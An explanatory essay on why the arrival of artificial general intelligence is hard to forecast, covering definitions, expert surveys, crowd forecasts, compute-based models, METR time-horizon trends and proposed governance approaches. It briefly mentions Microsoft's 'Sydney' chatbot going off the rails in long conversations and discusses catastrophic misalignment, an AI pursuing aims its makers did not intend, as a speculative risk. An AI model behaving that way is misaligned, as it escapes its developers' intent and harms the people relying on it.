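# Why artificial general intelligence is hard to predict, and what guardrails have been proposed for it

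## What AGI, prediction and guardrails mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later made it popular among computer scientists. For a long time AGI seemed remote. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reports that many of the largest AI organisations now hope to build it within about ten years, but calls both the pace of progress and its effects on society unpredictable.

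Governments, companies and researchers have proposed guardrails for AGI, including some for systems that do not exist yet. Whether it makes sense to write rules for AGI before understanding it depends on what is unknown, and people who argue about AGI often have different unknowns in mind.

### Definitions of AGI

The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a widely quoted definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording leaves open how much work counts as "most" and which humans set the standard. Which work is valuable also changes over time. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, point out that a task tends to lose economic value once machines do it cheaply. People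 then turn to other work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018. OpenAI has since become less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by its chief executive, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. This definition covers every task, rather than most tasks as in the charter, and also requires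 machines to be cheaper than human workers.

Morris and colleagues object to treating AGI as a single threshold. "Levels of AGI" grades a system by how well it performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds for "Expert" and "Exceptional" are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system must demonstrate its ability but need not be deployed, since law, ethics or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at about the "Exceptional" level and many other definitions of AGI at "Competent".

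Because these definitions differ, two forecasters could agree on everything about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A system that drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software about as well as the median professional, and learns new office tasks when shown how, could be a Competent AGI. If it cannot wire a house and costs more to run than the people it might replace, it is not HLMI. It probably fails OpenAI's test too, since it equals skilled workers without outperforming them.

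The same label can refer to different forecasting targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, gives an older survey wording for HLMI, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The report also describes another survey target, the "full automation of labor", as requiring economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption for that target too. This mistake turns a forecast about what machines could do into one about whether employers will use them.

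To show what the most capable systems can do in late 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Several entries rest on the developers' own accounts. Researchers disagree about whether any such system counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already qualified because they were general. Morris and colleagues replied that generality without reliable performance is not enough, and Genewein and colleagues still describe AGI as a future development.

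### What a forecast can be about

Forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that discussions of AGI tend to treat as one. A capability exists once one system has it, most likely inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability. Society begins to change when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

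Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Forecasters do disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last, but much of their apparent disagreement about dates disappears once they say which stage they mean.

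The stages also affect when to act. A dangerous capability can matter before anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues propose tying security measures to what systems can do, and letting labour and education policy follow observed economic change. They cite war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

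Within these stages lie four separate things that someone might try to predict:

- When AGI will arrive. The answer depends on the definition, and also on money, computing hardware and ideas that nobody has had yet.
- What a given system can do. Morris and colleagues note that people associate AGI with "emergent" capabilities, meaning abilities that the developer did not explicitly anticipate.
- What the system will do in a given case. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", could hold a conversation, and it went off the rails when conversations ran long. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected users to go beyond a handful of turns.
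- What follows for society. This depends on the system and on what firms, governments and individuals choose to do with it.

Being able to predict one of these is of limited help in predicting the others. Someone who knew the month AGI would arrive might still not know how it would respond to an ambiguous instruction. Someone might also predict the economic effects without knowing how fast the technology will advance. Narayanan and Kapoor think those effects will unfold over decades, and they say their argument holds even if technical progress speeds up without limit. Altman, who leads a company trying to build AGI, expects the emergent behaviour of AI to become harder to predict as the technology advances. That could be true even if computing power or test scores follow quite regular trends.

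### Risk and uncertainty

There are different ways of not knowing the future, so it is too simple to call AGI unpredictable. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. An insurer does not know which drivers will crash next year, but it can set a price using records of millions of similar drivers. Nobody has such records for a technology without precedent.

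Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can be justified by a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, as in car insurance. It can also be justified by a precise model, as in poker, where the composition of the deck fixes the odds. They argue that AI risk has neither, so published probabilities of catastrophe are personal judgements, and these often differ by orders of magnitude.

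Later work on policy calls the harder condition deep uncertainty, in which experts agree neither on a model of how things work nor on the probabilities to put into it. Analysts in this tradition, many of them at RAND, recommend plans that do tolerably well across many futures over the best plan for the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues apply this advice to AGI, arguing that governments should spend less effort on predicting when AGI will arrive and more on preparing for a range of outcomes, as military planners prepare for contingencies whose probability they cannot agree on.

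Even under deep uncertainty, Sarma and colleagues find predictive signal in some of the inputs to AI, such as the growth of computing power and investment. This is more compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism than it may seem. A steady trend in computing power can support a forecast of next year's computing power, but it does not supply a reference class for catastrophes that have never happened. Predicting such catastrophes from the trend requires assumptions about which experts disagree.

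Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish uncertainty that study can remove from uncertainty that only time removes. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined unless someone intervened, so the uncertainty came from imprecise measurement, and further observation settled the matter. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, better measurement would not help much, because the outcome depends on crises and decisions that have not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call this uncertainty "stochastic".

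They class catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk, like the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research may be able to show whether it is. They argue against drastic restrictions partly on the grounds that such risks are speculative.

The asteroid analogy is helpful but limited. Forecasts of AI can change what developers build and what governments permit, whereas an asteroid's path does not depend on what astronomers publish. Sarma and colleagues count this feedback among the limitations of current forecasting. Whether future systems are misaligned will also depend partly on design choices that nobody has made yet, and that part of the uncertainty seems closer to the case of nuclear war. Astronomers also had years before 2032 to resolve their uncertainty. Researchers would have to resolve theirs about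 misalignment before the systems could do serious harm, and even if that is possible in principle, it is unclear how long it would take.

Testing can largely establish what an existing system can do, even if the tests are difficult. When AGI will arrive and how it will affect society depend much more on future choices, so no amount of measurement today could settle those questions completely.

### Guardrails and the four ways to govern a technology

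A guardrail is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to keep AI development or use within safe limits. Engineers sometimes use the word only for filters that block harmful requests or answers. The wider sense also includes a company's rule against releasing a model until it passes certain tests, and a law that requires developers to get a licence.

Any such measure has to come either before or after its makers understand the harm. Each choice has a drawback, because rules are easiest to impose while a technology's effects are still unknown. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sort the ways of governing a new technology by this timing and by whether they tend to permit or restrict the technology. Their examples are in brackets.

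| | Tends to permit | Tends to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| In response to harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with a self-driving car) |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger using scientific evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits a new chemical, which laboratories can test in cells and animals. Its weakness is that analysts fill gaps in the data with assumptions, which can determine the result. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic compounds, that can differ 1,600-fold despite being based on the same experimental evidence.

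Precaution reverses the burden of proof by holding a technology back until someone shows it is safe. Marchant and Stevens favour it for experiments that make flu viruses more contagious, where one escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. But they complain that its supporters have mostly declined to say how much evidence of danger should trigger restrictions or how much evidence of safety should lift them. Precaution also tends to ignore the harm of going without a useful technology.

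Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. Courts deal with harms that have actually happened, victims receive compensation, and manufacturers have a reason to take care. But a victim has to prove the cause. Someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes might not know whose product caused it, and the manufacturer might no longer exist by the time the illness appeared. Compensation is also a poor remedy for death, as the history of asbestos showed.

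Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. An electricity network is resilient if few homes lose power in a storm and the company soon reconnects those that do. People have to set up measures beforehand, such as monitoring, backup systems or a "kill switch" that disables a faulty machine, although these help mainly after something has gone wrong. Marchant and Stevens expect any sensible regime to mix all four approaches, and they think strong resilience reduces the need for precaution.

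Marchant and Stevens put AI under resilience in 2017 because they judged that the danger of a superintelligence destroying humanity was "diffuse and distant" and did not justify giving up the benefits of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have since favoured resilience too, mainly because they think nobody can know the risks of AI before people put it to use. Yet Marchant and Stevens qualify their preference by saying that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. In 2026 it is harder to assume that the danger is distant, since Genewein and colleagues think that AGI may come within a decade or less. Whether society could recover from the worst failures of such a system is a separate question.

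## Why the arrival date of AGI is hard to forecast

Published central estimates of when AGI will arrive run from the early 2030s to the end of the century. Forecasters reach these dates by surveying experts, pooling the guesses of large crowds, or estimating when computers will be powerful enough. There are reasons to distrust all three methods. In surveys, for example, a change of wording can move the answer by more than half a century.

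### Expert surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the largest surveys. It emails researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues and asks some of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, will exist. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked other participants about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year when the respondents' combined forecast reached 50%.

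| Answers collected | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first two rows come from Grace and colleagues. The third comes from a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, summarises that survey. The table gives the dates for even odds, but the forecasts behind them are very spread out. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2047 and a 10% chance of existing by 2027.

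The thirteen-year drop in the median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is a reason to distrust both figures. The surveys were only fourteen months apart, though AI Impacts calls that period eventful because it included the release of ChatGPT. If about a year of news can move the median that far, the 2022 respondents cannot have known the date to within thirteen years, and it is unclear why the 2023 respondents would have known it much better. The pool of respondents also changed, from 738 people at two venues to 2,778 at six, which may explain some of the drop.

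The dates in the latest survey may also be skewed by who answered. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, of whom 2,052 replied, and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. This could make the dates too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. But people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to go into AI research, which would make the dates too early. Without a record of past accuracy, nobody can say which bias is larger.

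The difference between the two columns is harder to explain than the changes from year to year. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it decades later. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant received a random selection of the questions, so differences between the groups answering each question are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap is a framing effect, insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests instead that respondents expect people to keep machines out of at least one job. Respondents may have been thinking of this, although the survey told them to ignore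 adoption.

Even with a fixed definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely HLMI is by certain years, and others in which year it will reach certain probabilities. A person with a settled view should give matching answers to both. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects within a single definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. This suggests that many respondents work out a date when asked, rather than reporting a forecast they had already considered.

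A survey with a different design gave a later date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. The institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

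People who quote the 2050 figure can easily leave out the condition. A forecaster who held exactly the median views would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median expert put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this forecaster would reach an overall probability of 50% around 2057.

Panelists also have to forecast when a majority of them will agree that AGI exists, so each must predict the others' judgement as well as the technology. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of framing. A footnote to the 2026 results describes a different, more demanding target, a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

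Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if we knew which expert was right, that expert's forecast would still span a wide range. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

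### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and be scored for accuracy. Forecasts can only be scored if someone can settle the question, so each question has criteria set in advance. For its question on the "first general AI system", Metaculus requires a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also score highly on exam and programming benchmarks and assemble a model car from written instructions. The correct answer will be the date a developer publicly announces a system that meets all the criteria.

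This target is much narrower than HLMI. A machine that could do every task better than people could also pass the tests, but one that passed the tests might still be unable to run a hospital ward. The ability to pass them therefore cannot arrive later than HLMI and may arrive much earlier, so a consistent forecaster would give it at least as high a probability by any given year, and a median date that is no later. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes forecasts on such platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is less straightforward, because the panel's AGI doesn't have to handle a model car but does have to outperform very good professionals in every office job.

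Sarma and colleagues trace the Metaculus median forecast for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Elsewhere they describe the forecasts as having shrunk to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, which suggests that the median then moved later by two or three years. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 for AGI and August 2028 for an easier question about "weakly general" AI.

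Crowds have a good record on well-specified questions that resolve soon, partly because forecasters can learn from their scores. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2060 will not learn much from a score for decades. On platforms where people bet real money, a long-range bet also ties up that money, so few people trade and a wealthy participant with an interest in the answer can move the price. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason for caution, since people with stakes in AI companies might want others to believe that AGI will arrive soon.

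### Biological anchors

Models based on computing power replace the question "when will AGI arrive?" with several smaller ones. The most influential is by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) for the funder Open Philanthropy. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation has four steps:

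1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Cotra used biology as a guide. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Other anchors lay in between, and she gave each a weight.
2. Estimate the cost. The price of an operation falls as chips improve, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed.
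3. Estimate how much a developer would spend on one training run. Spending can grow quickly at first, but eventually it has to slow down because no project can take an ever larger share of the economy.
4. Find the first year in which a developer could afford the required computation. Since every input is uncertain, the result is a probability for each year.

In 2020 this gave a median of around 2050. The first step does most to determine the answer. Let *R* be the computation required, *A* the computation that a developer can afford today, and *g* the factor by which affordable computation grows each year, counting better algorithms as growth. The wait in years is then

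log(*R*/*A*) / log(*g*).

If the estimate of *R* is too low by a factor of a thousand, and affordable computation quadruples every year, the forecast date will be five years too early. If growth has slowed to a doubling every two years because spending has reached its limit, the date will be twenty years too early. An error of this size is small compared with the seventeen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation alone vary by orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers measure, and that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the result by decades.

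The model can still be useful because, by the same formula, even large errors in *R* shift the forecast by only a few years while computation grows very fast. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that biological anchors can put bounds on the date but cannot pinpoint it. But even the bounds assume that enough computation, with the methods available by then, will produce the abilities in question, and data on chips cannot test that assumption. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, the model may give a date when developers can afford the computation but still do not know how to build AGI with it.

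Faster growth in computation and better algorithms have since moved the estimates earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite models of this kind, reworked with newer data, that give central estimates around 2030. Estimates from more elaborate models have also shifted. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will fully automate coding, which it treats as a step towards superintelligence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because its forecasters changed an assumption and now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November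 update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Problems that every method shares

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires many forecasts and their outcomes. Forecasters do not agree that AGI has arrived, so nobody has a record of right and wrong answers about it. Some predictions are now close enough to test. The AI company Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Even if everyone came to agree on whether that had happened, one case would be little evidence of calibration.

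Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that forecasters tended to put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. A predicted date that keeps moving back like this carries no information about the technology. Forecasters may choose that range because it is near enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. Sarma and colleagues warn that the finding relies on a small dataset.

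The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern only in part. The median forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 or 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. The wait shrank by 27 years in eight years, whereas it would have stayed the same if the date were constantly receding. So the respondents were probably reacting to something real. But the two latest medians fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range, and the next few surveys will be a better test of whether the date has stopped receding.

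In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters (people who had proved their skill at forecasting other events) and experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes a four-stage process over four months that gave participants incentives to make accurate predictions and to provide persuasive reasons for them. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI at the end. This suggests that missing information was not the only cause of their disagreement, because months of argument should have given each group the information that the other had.

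That disagreement was about risk, so it is only indirect evidence about dates. On dates, the two groups can be close. The superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel gave a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median. The tournament does show that the skill at short-range questions that earned superforecasters their reputation did not give the two groups a shared way to settle a long-range one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that its median expert was too cautious even about near-term benchmark scores.

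Forecasts of AGI can also hasten or delay its arrival. An investor who believes that AGI is five years away may pay for data centres that bring it closer, while a government that believes the same may restrict training and delay it. Large technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI infrastructure, and Sarma and colleagues consider whether this spending is itself a forecast, made by firms with money at stake. They point out that the firms spending the most often also publish the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the spending support each other. A firm might also spend heavily while doubting that AGI is near, because it does not want to risk a competitor getting there first.

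An unconditional date for AGI is partly a prediction about politics and business. In the survey published in 2026, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The date depends partly on which of these preferences prevails. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected date changes under different levels of investment or different policies. These are more useful to a government because they let it compare the likely effects of acting and doing nothing.

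### Whether there is one date to predict

A more basic objection is that AGI may have no arrival date. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 framework by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides general intelligence into ten areas and scores systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical weaknesses in basic areas such as long-term memory. If progress remains this uneven, there may never be a single moment when AI moves from below human level to above it.

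Because AI's abilities are uneven, different definitions of AGI can give different arrival dates. HLMI requires machines to master every task, so it arrives only when they master the last one. A single difficult skill could delay it for decades after AI had transformed most office work. A definition that requires only "most" tasks could be met far sooner, because it doesn't depend on the hardest ones. The gap between these dates grows as abilities become more uneven.

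Some researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. By this definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to represent the field. But respondents had the same definition and could use the same systems, so more evidence about when future systems will arrive would not resolve their disagreement.

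Some dates are still meaningful despite this objection. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a maximum cost, so in principle someone could check whether a system meets it. But uneven abilities undermine the idea that any such threshold is the important one. Sarma and colleagues accept that dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity or biology may come before AGI, however it is defined. A government that had the correct date for AGI could still prepare too late for these abilities.

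### Agreement between methods

The main reply to these doubts is that between 2020 and early 2026, estimates from surveys of researchers, amateur forecasters on Metaculus and models of computing power all shifted toward an earlier arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the evidence, though they add that all the methods have significant limitations. A flaw in questionnaires is unlikely to explain a shift that also appears in estimates based on computing power.

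This deserves less weight if the methods are not independent, and there are good reasons to think they are not very independent. They respond to the same events. The large fall in the survey medians came after the release of ChatGPT, and Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often move to earlier dates after major model releases. If impressive chatbots are a misleading guide to general ability, they would have misled both the survey respondents and the crowd. The forecasters can also read each other's work. Someone who enters a date on Metaculus may have looked up Cotra's report or the latest survey, and survey respondents hear the predictions of company leaders.

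Some of the models are also closely related. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Direct Approach, which gives transformative AI a median date of 2036 on its default inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* explains that the model is similar to Cotra's but estimates how much computation is needed from scaling laws, the observed relation between computation and performance. This improves on Cotra's model by replacing its most doubtful input. But both models still assume that enough computation produces transformative AI, so their agreement cannot support that assumption.

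Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, three estimates are only as informative as about 1.15 independent ones. The 0.8 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

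The methods also agree much more on direction than on the date. In 2026 the available medians included the early 2030s on Metaculus, 2042 for HLMI, 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel if AGI comes this century, and 2098 for the full automation of labour. Differences in definition explain some of this spread, but the gap between HLMI and full automation is a reason not to assume they explain all of it.

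The shared movement is nevertheless decent evidence that forecasters in 2020 expected slower progress than they got. But it isn't a good reason to expect next year's dates to be earlier still. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year already has a reason to move it today, and once she has, the next revision could go either way.

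## The case that trends are regular enough to plan by

A government may be able to plan without a date for AGI if it knows roughly what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. Some measures of their abilities have risen quite steadily for years. People who plan by these trends can accept most of the criticisms of AGI forecasts, because they only need to claim that a trend that has lasted through several generations of models will probably last through one or two more.

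The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's set of test tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current method, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

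1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
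4. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* / 4^(1/β). On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's first results for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. To get from succeeding half the time to succeeding four times in five, GPT-5 needed tasks more than five times shorter.

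A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works unattended, since AI systems usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

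### The trend since GPT-4

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks than the original paper. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that inflated some recent values by up to about a fifth. The horizon still grew roughly 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months.

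METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The trend has steepened, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the recent data.

Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks had only a few successful attempts, or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the growth rate is unaffected. ErnestScribbler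 could not rule out that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

The original tasks all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends, although the data were often less reliable and the horizons differed a great deal.

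A second series comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023.

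The match is less impressive than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured. The index is more useful for checking what happened after models became too capable for METR's tasks, and it shows no sign of a slowdown.

### What the trend implies

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI systems will have a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16, which takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The following dates are arithmetic and not a forecast by METR:

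| Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 days | March 2027 |
| 131 days | 443 days | July 2027 |
| 196 days | 663 days | March 2028 |

If the starting value were systematically off by a factor of 2.3, these dates would move by 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to eight months depending on the trend. They would still span a far narrower range than published dates for AGI, which is the main appeal of planning by trends. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI is distant. On any of the three trends, a government should have that revision ready by 2028.

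The original METR paper reached similar dates with older data. In *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, a discussion of the paper, a co-author recalled that the extrapolated date for AI to complete month-long tasks was 2027 or 2029–2030, depending on the trend used.

### How dated forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and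 she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

Other forecasters have also been too cautious, including the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who underestimated benchmark scores. People who extended the past trend would have made better forecasts than many experts who used their judgement.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, shows the opposite risk. Its forecasters expected the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. In August 2025, commenters replying to tdo pointed out that the scenario predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. One commenter called the GPT-5 result strong evidence against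 the scenario's model.

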